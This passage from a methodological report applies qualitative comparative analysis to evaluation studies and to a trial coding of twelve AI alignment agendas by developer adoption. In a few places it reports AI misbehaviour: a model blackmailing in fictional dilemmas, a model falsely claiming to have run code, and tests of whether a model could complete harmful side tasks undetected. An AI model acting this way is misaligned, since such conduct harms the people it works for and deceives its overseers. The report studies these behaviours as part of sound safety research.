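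They ran the analysis with the remaining 11 conditions, repeated it with the eight that appeared in the resulting formula, and then looked for others they could remove. The final result has three paths to uptake:

| Path | Projects |
| --- | --- |
| Credibility\*communication\*engagement\*demand\*influence | 8 |
| Credibility\*aligned implementation\*~policy-relevant gap | 1 |
| Credibility\*communication\*policy-relevant gap\*~influence | 1 |

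Consistency and coverage are both perfect, and no project is on more than one path.

One project on the main path studied heat waves in the Indian city of Ahmedabad. The researchers showed the city government estimates of how many people had died in a 2010 heat wave, and the city became a partner in the project. It adopted a heat plan in 2013 and set aside $100,000 for the first measures.

### How much of the result could be luck

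A perfect fit is easy to get with so many conditions. Eleven conditions make 2,048 rows. A calculation for this reference placed 20 projects in those rows at random and decided their outcomes by coin flip, which gave about a 95% chance of no contradictions. Leaving aside credibility, the published formulas contain six conditions, which make 64 rows and lower the chance to about 23%. That figure understates the role of luck because the evaluators chose the six conditions after seeing earlier results.

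The main path is more convincing than these figures suggest. All eight projects that had both demand and communication succeeded. If ten successes were distributed among 20 projects at random, a given group of eight would contain only successes about once in 2,800 tries. Eleven conditions form 55 pairs, so even if the evaluators had searched them all, a pair with a record this strong would appear by chance at most 2% of the time. Neither demand nor communication had a revised cutoff.

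The other two paths are far weaker, since each rests on a single project, which has an even chance of succeeding by luck. The second path also seems to imply that projects should not address a policy-relevant gap. In the published figures, eight projects were well aligned with CDKN's work during implementation. Seven addressed a policy-relevant gap, and four of those succeeded. The eighth did not address one and also succeeded. The formula includes "no policy-relevant gap" because that condition separates this one success from the three failures, which is poor evidence that ignoring policy helps.

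Scholz and colleagues call credibility necessary because all ten successful projects had it. But only three of the 20 projects lacked it. If credibility made no difference, all three would still fall among the ten failures about 10.5% of the time, according to another calculation for this reference. The evidence is therefore weak, although CDKN had expected credibility to matter, so it wasn't simply the best fit among 13 candidates. The finding also depends on a generous score. The project on the second path counted as credible because its team had submitted a paper to a journal, which apparently never published it. Under a stricter rule, only nine of the ten successes would have been credible, just short of the usual requirement of more than 90%.

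The data also can't show which parts of the main path matter. In the parsimonious solution, demand\*communication covers the same eight projects as demand\*engagement\*influence. A funder could conclude either that a project with demand needs good communication or that it needs engaged policymakers and influence on wider debates, since both explanations fit all 20 projects.

A more basic problem is that some of the conditions may be partly results of uptake. A project could get the top score for engagement if outsiders asked for its outputs after it had ended. Influence on debates included citations and invitations that may have come after policymakers began using the work. The evaluators write that success in influencing policy often shaped a project's alignment with CDKN during implementation. Demand is less affected because the evaluators looked for it mainly in the original proposals.

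The low cutoff for uptake matters too. *Qualitative Comparative Analysis as an Evaluation Tool* (Pattyn, Molenveld and Befani, 2018) describes an evaluation with a stricter cutoff, which examined whether journalism in Kenya and Tanzania led powerful people to respond. If an official explained or justified their conduct but took no action, that response counted as more out of the set than in it. Under a similar rule, some climate projects that counted as successes could have counted as failures. Readers can't test this, because Scholz and colleagues don't publish the scores of individual projects.

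### What the evaluators learned

The evaluators themselves warn that selecting early projects may have biased the results, that the people who chose the conditions also helped to score them, and that yes-or-no coding treats a funded city plan and a training course as the same outcome. They add that policymakers may not admit what influenced them, and that staff who remember a project have often left by the time its effects appear.

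They also found the method harder than they expected. They needed outside help with the software and found little guidance for beginners. They recommend QCA mainly to organizations that already collect most of the data, and regard its results as one piece of evidence among several.

The analysis helped CDKN mainly by challenging its assumptions. Staff had believed that earlier relationships with policymakers, alignment with CDKN's strategy and plans for continuing the work were important. But earlier relationships and continuation plans appear in none of the three paths, and alignment appears only in the path with one project. Scholz and colleagues avoid calling such factors useless. In Ahmedabad, the researchers created the city's demand through an earlier relationship, so that relationship mattered even though it isn't in the formula.

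### Who kept encrypting their email

A study of individual users bears more closely on whether people keep using an awkward safety technique. PGP is a long-established system for encrypting email, and laboratory studies have repeatedly found it hard to learn. In *The Motivated Can Encrypt (Even with PGP)*, Borradaile, Kretschmer and colleagues (2021) followed up people, mostly political activists, who had attended PGP workshops. They invited 71, received 26 responses and kept 19. Ten of the 19 still used PGP between 6 and 40 months after training.

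The study had five conditions: whether the person found the software easy, had a personal reason to use encryption, wanted to protect a group, belonged to a community that used secure technology, and engaged in high-risk activism. The 19 people filled 12 of the 32 rows, and one row was contradictory. Nine of the ten who continued fit this formula:

easy\*(personal reason + ~high risk) → continued use

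Those who stopped had more varied reasons. Eight of the nine fit at least one of three paths: they found PGP difficult and belonged to a community with other secure tools, found it difficult and took high risks, or took high risks without a personal reason to use encryption. The two formulas never predict both outcomes for the same combination of conditions, so they avoid the contradictory assumptions that separate analyses of success and failure can make. But they also predict an outcome for 17 of the 20 combinations that nobody in the study had, and the study's data can't test those predictions.

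Borradaile and colleagues expected activists with more to fear from surveillance to keep using encryption, but found the opposite. They suggest that these activists may plan sensitive actions face to face, or may tolerate more risk. One participant said that law enforcement could find most of their personal information online anyway.

The pattern has fewer contradictory rows than chance would usually produce. If everyone stayed in the same row and coin flips decided who continued, at most one row would be contradictory about 9% of the time, according to a calculation made for this reference. However, the researchers also tried other conditions, including demographics and time since training, and reported only those that fit a hypothesis and showed a pattern.

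The role of ease is also uncertain. Nine of the 11 people who found PGP easy continued using it, compared with one of the eight who didn't. But the same survey asked how easy PGP was and whether people still used it, and someone who had used it for two years would probably find it easier than someone who gave up after a week. Engineers' ratings of a technique's cost could have the same problem.

People who had stopped may also have been too embarrassed to reply, and the researchers got no responses from two groups involved in higher-risk activism. Borradaile and colleagues seem right to call their work exploratory.

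### Three attempts to explain successful subsidies

The climate evaluators revised their model several times using the same 20 projects. *The potential of consecutive qualitative comparative analysis as a systematic strategy* (Krupnik, Szczucka and colleagues, 2023) instead describes a series of analyses of Polish subsidies for research and development. In each analysis, the researchers counted a company as successful if it earned income from the subsidized research.

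| Analysis | Companies | Evidence | Consistency | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 36 | Monitoring data | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 82 or 89 | Monitoring data | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 34 or 35 | Monitoring data and interviews | 0.96 | 1.00 |

(The article's text and figures give different numbers of companies for the last two analyses.)

In the first analysis, companies succeeded if they were larger than microenterprises and had experience bringing innovations to market. This agreed with earlier research, which suggested that subsidies help companies that already have an advantage. But follow-up interviews showed that the researchers had measured income too early and that some inexperienced microenterprises had also succeeded.

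The second analysis covered an earlier subsidy program, whose projects had ended at least three years before. The researchers read 69 papers to choose better conditions. They found seven paths but couldn't explain several of them. For example, working with a subcontractor seemed to matter, but the monitoring data didn't show why.

The researchers then asked the companies in the second analysis for interviews and analyzed those that agreed. This time they could interpret all seven paths. Inexperienced companies could succeed by cooperating formally with partners that had the skills they lacked. The "subcontractor" condition from the second analysis had become a more meaningful one.

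The rising consistency doesn't prove that the third model is the best. Krupnik and colleagues had merged 12 of their 13 detailed conditions into five broader ones, and they say that many alternative models would have fit the data well. They chose among these using what they knew about the companies. That is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but testing it requires different companies. The researchers hope others will try the model on different subsidies.

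For alignment research, the most useful lesson is that one analysis can guide the next. The first analysis covered companies that had started their projects three years earlier, and the later ones covered companies that had finished theirs three years earlier. A researcher could code a dozen programs now, record the resulting formula, and in two years check it against new programs and against what has since happened to the original dozen.

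### Experience and leadership in public health

A study of American public health programs also found that success didn't always require experience. Kane, Hinnant and colleagues (2017), in *Pathways to Program Success*, examined 22 programs from an initiative to reduce smoking and obesity in 50 communities. A program succeeded if it completed about 60% of the objectives in its work plan. There were two paths:

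experience\*history of collaboration + ~experience\*leadership support → most objectives completed

Experienced programs succeeded if they had worked with partners before, and inexperienced ones succeeded if they had support from leaders. *Pathways to Program Success* favors the more plausible interpretation, that a program can make up for something it lacks. The result does not show that inexperience helped.

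A program with modest objectives can complete 60% of them without improving health much, so this outcome can be a weak measure of success. Adoption is a similarly weak measure if even a developer's smallest pilot counts as adoption.

### Choosing which cases to study further

None of these formulas shows how the conditions produced success. To find out, researchers use process tracing, in which they reconstruct the steps that led to the outcome in a single case and look for the evidence each step should have left. For an alignment technique, that evidence could include the date of a test result, a message in which an engineer cites the result, and the minutes of the meeting where the developer decided whether to use the technique.

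Schneider and Rohlfing (2014), in *Case studies nested in fuzzy-set QCA on sufficiency*, explain how to use a QCA to help choose cases. The table applies their main types to the path L\*M (low cost and a measured benefit).

| Type of case | Example | What to find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical | A cheap, measured technique that a developer adopted | How cost and measurement led to adoption |
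| Deviant for consistency | A cheap, measured technique that no developer adopted | What was missing or got in the way |
| Deviant for coverage | An adopted technique that is on none of the paths | Which other route led to adoption |

In a typical case, the researcher has to examine each condition separately, asking whether the developer would still have adopted the technique if it had cost more, and whether it would have done so without the measurement. These questions are easiest to answer if the program is on only one path, because a second path could have led to adoption anyway.

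A formula with acceptable consistency can still have many deviant cases. Schneider and Rohlfing reanalyze data on how far parliaments and heads of state can control governments in 43 democracies. Their formula has a consistency of 0.75, which meets a conventional minimum, but only five countries are fully typical of it. Another five are on a path but don't have the outcome, and eight have the outcome to a lesser degree than their place on the path implies. Eight more have the outcome without being on any path.

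The climate study had no deviant cases because its formula fit perfectly. The evaluators wrote up four successes, including the only project on each of the smaller paths. They chose Ahmedabad, which was on the main path, partly because colleagues considered it one of CDKN's most successful projects. The other example from the main path was a set of 25 games that taught people about climate risks. The World Bank and several universities used the games, but there was little concrete change in policy.

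The formula puts these two projects on the same path, but they seem to have succeeded in different ways. In Ahmedabad, one city government helped write a plan and then paid for it. The games spread through many organizations, and the evaluators thought their novelty and CDKN's flexible funding had helped. An explanation based only on Ahmedabad would not fit the games.

The published figures imply that two failed projects had demand but not good communication, and that three had good communication but not demand. The report doesn't describe any of these five projects, though they would have made useful comparisons. If demand and communication really worked together, the projects' histories should show it. For example, policymakers might have asked for the research and then found the results unusable, or received a clear summary of something they didn't need.

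Merging conditions can also mix different processes. In the third Polish analysis, a company had "formal cooperation" if a public research unit worked as its subcontractor or if another company helped it to sell the product. Tracing how a university improved one company's technology explains little about a company whose partner found it customers. Joining conditions with "or" may help shorten a truth table, but the researcher needs to trace at least one case of each kind.

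### An evaluation that combined both methods

Dershem, Komakhidze and Berianidze (2023), in *Simple but not simplistic*, used QCA and then process tracing to evaluate small projects by US Peace Corps volunteers in the country of Georgia. Volunteers carried out 270 projects between 2010 and 2019, such as setting up school libraries, running youth camps and teaching business skills. Each project had a grant of at most $2,500. The evaluators rated 82 of the projects as successful, using a rubric they had developed with program staff.

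For the QCA, the researchers chose 12 successes and 18 failures, including the best and worst projects, and reduced a list of 40 possible conditions to ten. The 30 projects filled 28 of the 1,024 truth-table rows, and only two rows contained more than one project. If coin flips had decided the outcomes, there would still have been no contradictions 25% of the time, according to a calculation made for this report.

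The parsimonious solution included a path with two conditions, a needs assessment and a local trainer. All six projects with both conditions succeeded. The corresponding intermediate path added three more conditions: a focus on building skills, support from an influential local person, and help with administration. This longer path covered five of the 12 successes. Program staff preferred it because it matched their experience and because the shorter one left out the support that volunteers needed.

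The evaluators then traced two successes on the longer path. They chose a 2017 youth camp because its records were detailed, and used software to find the most similar successful project. They concluded that two of the five conditions had worked in sequence and the other three at the same time. At the camp, a needs assessment shaped the lessons. A local organization surveyed young women every year, and in 2017 it found that girls aged 13 to 17 wanted more information about health and reproductive rights, so it designed the lessons around those topics.

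The history also suggests that, for this camp, the formula's five conditions may all have been signs of one unmeasured cause, an experienced local partner. The same organization assessed the need, supplied the trainers, dealt with logistics and had good relations with local leaders, and it had been working with young people for almost 20 years. A volunteer who tried to arrange the five conditions separately might not get the same result. Similarly, good staff might be the reason an alignment team produces cheap techniques, measures their benefits carefully and knows people at a developer.

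Comparing two similar successes can show whether the same process occurred twice, but not what happens when a condition is missing. The scores that Dershem and colleagues published for all 30 projects include better comparisons. Project 20, a job-training project, succeeded, while project 18, a literacy project, failed. Of the ten conditions, they differ only in the needs assessment, which project 18 lacked. Project 12, a success, differs in the same way from projects 17 and 21, which both failed. Tracing one of these pairs would have better tested whether the needs assessment made the difference or whether the successful project had some other advantage that nobody had scored.

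## A trial coding of twelve alignment agendas

The Peace Corps evaluators could consult program staff and project records to score 30 projects. Someone comparing alignment agendas from outside has mostly papers and system cards, and the trial below codes twelve agendas from that public evidence. Every score is this report's own judgment. One coder assigned the scores in a single pass, already knowing which agendas developers had adopted, whereas the usual standard is two independent coders.

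### Earlier attempts

Two searches made for this reference, one on the web and one in a preprint archive, found no QCA of alignment agendas or AI safety organizations. They could easily have missed a study, so this is weak evidence that none exists.

The QCAs that turned up are about people who use AI. *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention* (2026) looks for combinations of conditions that are associated with students' intention to hide their use of AI. *Examining discontinuance of AI-mediated informal digital learning of English* (2026) does the same for university students who stop using AI to learn English. Both calibrate their fuzzy sets with the 95th, 50th and 5th percentiles of the sample, which Ragin accepts only as a last resort. The concealment study also sets a minimum of eight students per truth table row, which only one row could reach with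 twelve agendas.

Researchers who study AI safety organizations and strategy have used other methods. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) compares what the first government institutes do, and *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on 17 interviews with experts about strategy. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts organizations and staff by category, and estimates that the number of technical AI safety organizations has grown 24% a year. A list like that could supply cases for a QCA, but a researcher would still need to learn whether developers used each organization's work.

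### Rules and scores

The twelve agendas deliberately mix familiar training methods with theoretical work so that the outcome varies. The share of successes therefore says nothing about the field as a whole. All scores are crisp, and they follow four rules:

- **E (embedded team):** a frontier developer employed most of the people who led the early work, or worked closely with them for at least six months.
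- **L (low cost):** the technique adds little to what the developer spends on training or running the model. For running costs, the limit is 10%.
- **M (measured benefit):** in a published comparison, a model behaved better with the technique than without it, or people or other models supervised it better.
- **Used:** a frontier developer's own document says that it uses the technique to train or test a released model. Safeguards that run alongside the model count too.

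Leaving out the fourth condition, an outside requirement (R), keeps the trial within Marx and Dusa's limit of three conditions for twelve cases. A question mark in the table means a reasonable coder could choose the other score or the evidence is missing.

| Agenda | What it does | E | L | M | Used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning from human feedback | Trains a model on people's judgments of its answers | 1 | 1? | 1 | 1 |
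| Training on written principles | Trains a model to follow a document about its values | 1 | 1? | 1 | 1 |
| Deliberative alignment | Trains a model to reason about a safety policy before answering | 1 | 1? | 1 | 1? |
| Input and output classifiers | Screen conversations for dangerous content | 1 | 0? | 1 | 1 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether a model could help with weapons, hacking and similar harms | 1? | 1? | 0? | 1 |
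| Alignment auditing | Looks for deception and other misbehavior in simulated situations | 1 | 1? | 1? | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoders | Break a model's internal activity into interpretable features | 1? | 0? | 0? | 0? |
| Filtering of training data | Removes dangerous material before training | 1? | 1? | 1 | 1 |
| Debate | Has AI systems argue opposing answers before a judge | 1 | 0? | 1? | 0? |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Trains a strong model on a weaker model's labels | 1 | 1? | 1? | 0? |
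| Heuristic arguments | Seek formal explanations of a model's behavior that are less strict than proofs | 0 | 0? | 0? | 0? |
| Agent foundations | Studies goals, beliefs and decisions mathematically | 0 | 0? | 0 | 0? |

Of the 48 scores, 27 are doubtful, including all twelve for cost. The M scores for debate and weak-to-strong generalization are doubtful because the experiments used substitutes for the real problem. For example, researchers tested whether debate helps a judge answer reading-comprehension questions, which is quite different from supervising a released model.

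### Where developers say they use the techniques

The evidence is strongest for the two oldest training methods. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the data Anthropic used to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless was standard human-feedback data from chats. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that paid workers still help to improve the company's models by choosing between answers.

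The same card describes training meant to align the model's behavior with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". In an experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut a model's rate of blackmail in fictional dilemmas from 65% to 19%. This controlled comparison is better evidence than the improvement in recent Claude models, because Anthropic also changed other parts of those models' training.

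The coding of deliberative alignment is less certain. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists it, along with human feedback and constitutional training, as a major focus of alignment research on the later stages of training. OpenAI's researchers introduced the method in December 2024 and reported using it on the company's o-series reasoning models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "alignment values training", but the name alone doesn't show that this is the same method.

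According to Anthropic's September card, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has additional safeguards for general use. Fable's classifiers can end a conversation or pass it to a less capable model.

Developers report dangerous-capability evaluations at length. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. M is a doubtful 0 for this agenda because a test doesn't reduce harm by itself, and showing that testing makes releases safer would require a comparison that developers have little reason to run. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* describes evaluations as "arguably not itself safety work but a useful input".

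Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the automated behavioral audit the company's most comprehensive alignment test. It is debatable whether audits have a measured benefit. In their favor, Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on dilemmas similar to a particular test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. Without the audits, the developer could have mistaken a narrow improvement for a general one. However, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the evaluating models come mostly from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. OpenAI revised its system card for GPT-6 Astra six days after publication to add that observing no failures does not establish reliability.

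An agenda's coding can depend heavily on how broadly the agenda is defined, as it does for sparse autoencoders. In its analysis of Claude Mythos 5.1's internal activity, Anthropic used a different tool, a natural language autoencoder, which turns the activity into a written explanation. In one coding session, the model wrote that its new strategy won decisively "in my runs", but the explanations indicated that it had never run anything. Used would be a clear 1 for interpretability as a whole, but it is a doubtful 0 for sparse autoencoders, because an earlier model's card could still contain an example of their use.

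Developers filter training data for different purposes. OpenAI reports in its card for GPT-5.6 that it uses safety classifiers to reduce harmful or sensitive content in the data. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyber-related material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning environments for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on the company's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Because Moonshot used both measures together, the comparison doesn't show how much filtering the text achieved by itself. The model was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

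In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz attributes that model's weaker performance in hacking and biological threats partly to "avoiding relevant training". This may well be right, but the rule requires evidence from the developer, not a commentator.

The zeros for debate, weak-to-strong generalization, heuristic arguments and agent foundations are assumptions. The trial included no search of developers' documents for these four agendas, so any of these zeros could be wrong.

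### The truth table

| E | L | M | Agendas | Used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Human feedback, written principles, deliberative alignment, auditing, data filtering, weak-to-strong generalization | 5 of 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Classifiers, debate | 1 of 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Dangerous-capability evaluations | 1 of 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Sparse autoencoders | 0 of 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Heuristic arguments, agent foundations | 0 of 2 |
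| 0 | 0 | 1 | None | |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | None | |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | None | |

Five of the truth table's eight rows contain agendas, and three are empty. Two of the five are contradictory, meaning that agendas in the same row have different outcomes. In the first contradictory row, weak-to-strong generalization has a different outcome from the other agendas. In the second, developers use classifiers but apparently not debate.

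Software would still produce a formula. With a consistency cutoff of 0.8, the first and third rows count as successful, and the conservative solution is E\*L → adoption. The parsimonious solution is L alone. Its consistency and coverage are both 0.86, because six of the seven low-cost agendas succeeded and six of the seven successes were low-cost.

The formula may reflect only the coder's knowledge of the outcomes. The coder guessed the costs already knowing which agendas had succeeded, and it is easy to imagine that a technique developers use every day is affordable. The result passes a test against chance, since at least six of the seven low-cost agendas would succeed only 4.5% of the time if the seven successes fell at random among the twelve. But the test assumes that the scores don't depend on the outcomes, which may not hold here.

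The conservative solution is also fragile. Reversing the 27 doubtful scores one at a time changes it 11 times. The table gives some examples.

| Score reversed | Conservative solution |
| --- | --- |
| None | E\*L |
| Developers use sparse autoencoders | E\*L + E\*~M |
| Developers do not use deliberative alignment | E\*L\*~M |
| Developers use debate | E\*L + E\*M |
| Outside teams led the early work on data filtering | E\*L + L\*M |

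Read literally, the second and third formulas imply that some teams should not measure their technique's benefit. None of these formulas is worth reporting as a finding about alignment research.

The contradictory rows are more useful. Classifiers and debate have the same scores, but a developer can put a classifier in front of a finished model, while debate would change how the developer trains or supervises the model. Ease of adding a technique to an existing system might therefore be a better condition than cost.

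Dangerous-capability evaluations suggest that the coding lacks another condition, since developers use them without a measured benefit. Anthropic works with outside evaluators under its compliance framework, which covers California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. An outside requirement (R) may explain this success, but adding R would have exceeded the limit of three conditions.

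### Tightening the outcome

A developer can test a model without changing it. If the outcome is instead defined as a change in how the released model behaves, five agendas clearly qualify: human feedback, written principles, deliberative alignment, classifiers and data filtering. Deliberative alignment still has a question mark. Classifiers count because they change the answers users get, even though they leave the model's weights alone.

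Dangerous-capability evaluations and auditing are harder to score because neither changes a model's behavior directly, though both can lead a developer to make changes. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known chemical or biological weapons and released it with expanded biological safeguards. Because of the model's cyber capabilities, Anthropic also chose a temporarily wider safety margin against attempts to bypass the safeguards. It made a similar choice for Fable 5.1 and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless requests. The test results therefore help determine the answers that users of both models get.

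Auditing has had similar effects. Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training. The assessment revealed several problems, including harmful behavior in fictional dilemmas, and Anthropic later revised its safety training. But audits can also provide evidence about a model without changing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses the alignment assessment to support the claim that the models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment.

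The coding rule for such indirect effects determines the result.

| Definition of success | Successes | Conservative solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used in training or testing | 7 | E\*L |
| Changes behavior directly | 5 | None |
| Changes behavior directly, or by leading to new training | 6 | E\*L\*M |
| Changes behavior directly, or by leading to new training or safeguards | 7 | E\*L |

Under the second definition, the row with the most cases has four successes out of six, or 0.67, so no row reaches the cutoff and the analysis returns nothing. The fourth definition again counts both kinds of test and gives the same result as at the start.

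The stricter outcome also makes measured benefit look more important. All five agendas that change behavior directly have a measured benefit, compared with six of the seven that met the original definition. Part of the reason is that researchers can compare a model with and without a training method, while the benefit of a test depends on what people do with its results. Measured benefit therefore partly distinguishes training methods and safeguards from tests. A better study would analyze the two kinds separately, but twelve cases would be far too few for that.

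### Embedding and adoption

All seven agendas in use have an embedded team (E = 1), so embedding passes the test for a necessary condition. But ten of the twelve agendas have an embedded team. If embedding made no difference, there would still be a 15% chance that the two agendas without one were both among the five not in use.

The three empty rows are all for outside teams whose technique is cheap, has a measured benefit, or both. The two outside agendas in the table have neither, so we can't tell whether they failed because their teams worked outside a developer or because they had little that a developer could use. Agent foundations may not belong in the study, because it may fail the earlier test of whether adoption was possible.

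For agendas that began inside a developer, embedding and adoption can be almost the same event. OpenAI's researchers introduced deliberative alignment and reported its use on the company's models at the same time. *Teaching Claude Why* is evidence for three scores, because in it Anthropic researchers measured the benefit of a method that Anthropic was using. A developer may also hire people to work on techniques it already plans to use, in which case the plan explains both the team and the adoption.

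One way to separate them is to ask whether a developer adopted a technique that started elsewhere. Human feedback seems to pass this test, since researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017 and Anthropic uses it. But Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2017 paper while at OpenAI, later co-founded Anthropic, so the technique partly moved with its developers.

Another way is to code narrower cases. METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an unpaid agreement and ten business days of access, during which METR gave the model five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Under the earlier rubric, a single round of testing earns 0.33 for embedding, so METR counts as an outside team. The testing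 required little of Anthropic, which included the summary in the model card.

Adding METR's evaluation as a thirteenth case would fill one of the empty rows with a success. E would then be present in only seven of eight successes (0.88) and would fail the necessity test. However, METR also tested Claude Mythos 5.1, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a METR report on that model's successor. If the arrangement lasts long enough, a coder could raise METR's score to 0.67 and count it as embedded.

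There are other outside successes. Anthropic used an adapted part of LinuxArena, which Redwood Research built with EquiStamp, to test whether Mythos 5.1 could carry out harmful side tasks undetected. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. All of these are tests, which developers may accept more easily than an outside team's training method because they can run a test without redesigning how they train the model. This contrast between tests and training methods is more useful to a new outside team than anything in the formula, but it comes from a few examples and nobody has checked it systematically.

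### Costs that developers do not publish

The classifiers have the best overhead data of the twelve, but their score still depends on where the coder sets the limit. Raising it from 10% to 25% would put the 2025 version, at 23.7%, among the low-overhead agendas. All seven successes would then have low overhead, and L would pass the necessity test only because the limit had changed.

Kutasov and colleagues report how much data they used for training on written principles. Three million tokens (pieces of text) of advice on ethical dilemmas improved test scores as much as 85 million tokens of examples similar to the test. Token counts leave out the work of producing the text, so they are only partial evidence that the better method is also much cheaper. Claude drafted, reviewed and rewrote the material in several steps, and researchers tried many versions of the data. The counts also don't measure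 what share of Anthropic's training budget the method used.

The cost of audits is also hard to code. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 involved about 4,100 investigations, most of which contained many conversations. That could be expensive for a small organization but a trivial expense for a company that trains frontier models. METR was not paid for its evaluation and bore part of the cost itself, so the work may have been expensive even if the developer spent little.

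Besides taking compute, filtering out cyber-related data could weaken a model's general programming ability. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro kept its general coding skills, but the company had an obvious reason to present the trade-off favorably.

A researcher who can't find the costs could drop L. That leaves four rows, one of them empty. Developers use six of the eight agendas with an embedded team and a measured benefit, so this row's consistency is 0.75. A cutoff of 0.75 gives the formula E\*M, and a cutoff of 0.8 gives none.

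It would be better to ask developers for a few comparable figures for each technique, such as the share of computing it adds, the staff time it takes and the share of harmless requests it blocks. Even ranges would help. If a developer confirmed only that a safeguard costs less than 5% of the model's running costs, the coder could score L.

### When a zero means "not yet" or "not known"

A score of 0 for Used can mean that developers rejected a technique, that they haven't adopted it yet, that they use it without saying so, or that nobody has looked. Most of the failures in this trial scored 0 because nobody has looked. Excluding the four agendas that had no search leaves eight, all of which have embedded teams. Developers use seven of them. The only failure is sparse autoencoders, whose score is doubtful. If that score is wrong, no failures remain to compare with the successes.

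The outcome codes also depend on how long each agenda has had to reach a released model. OpenAI made models trained with human feedback the default for its paying developers in January 2022, more than four years after the 2017 paper. Under the three-year limit suggested earlier, human feedback would count as a failure, although it later became one of the most widely used alignment methods. Researchers at OpenAI published the idea of debate in 2018 and the first results on weak-to-strong generalization in December 2023. Both agendas are coded zero, but the codes aren't equivalent because debate has had at least five years longer to reach a released model.

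A longer limit of five years would count human feedback as a success, but would exclude any agenda whose first result came after December 2021, including deliberative alignment, the 2025 classifiers and weak-to-strong generalization. The researcher could instead record the year of each agenda's first result and of its first documented use, then repeat the analysis with several limits.

The sources also overrepresent companies that publish a lot. Much of the evidence for adoption here comes from Anthropic, whose September card runs to more than 200 pages. A developer with shorter reports might use the same techniques, or others, without leaving any record. The most valuable work for the next version of the table would be to search every major developer's cards for all twelve agendas, then ask the developers about each apparent failure. The coder could then score a technique as 0 if a developer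 confirmed considering and rejecting it, and leave out the other apparent failures until their status was known.
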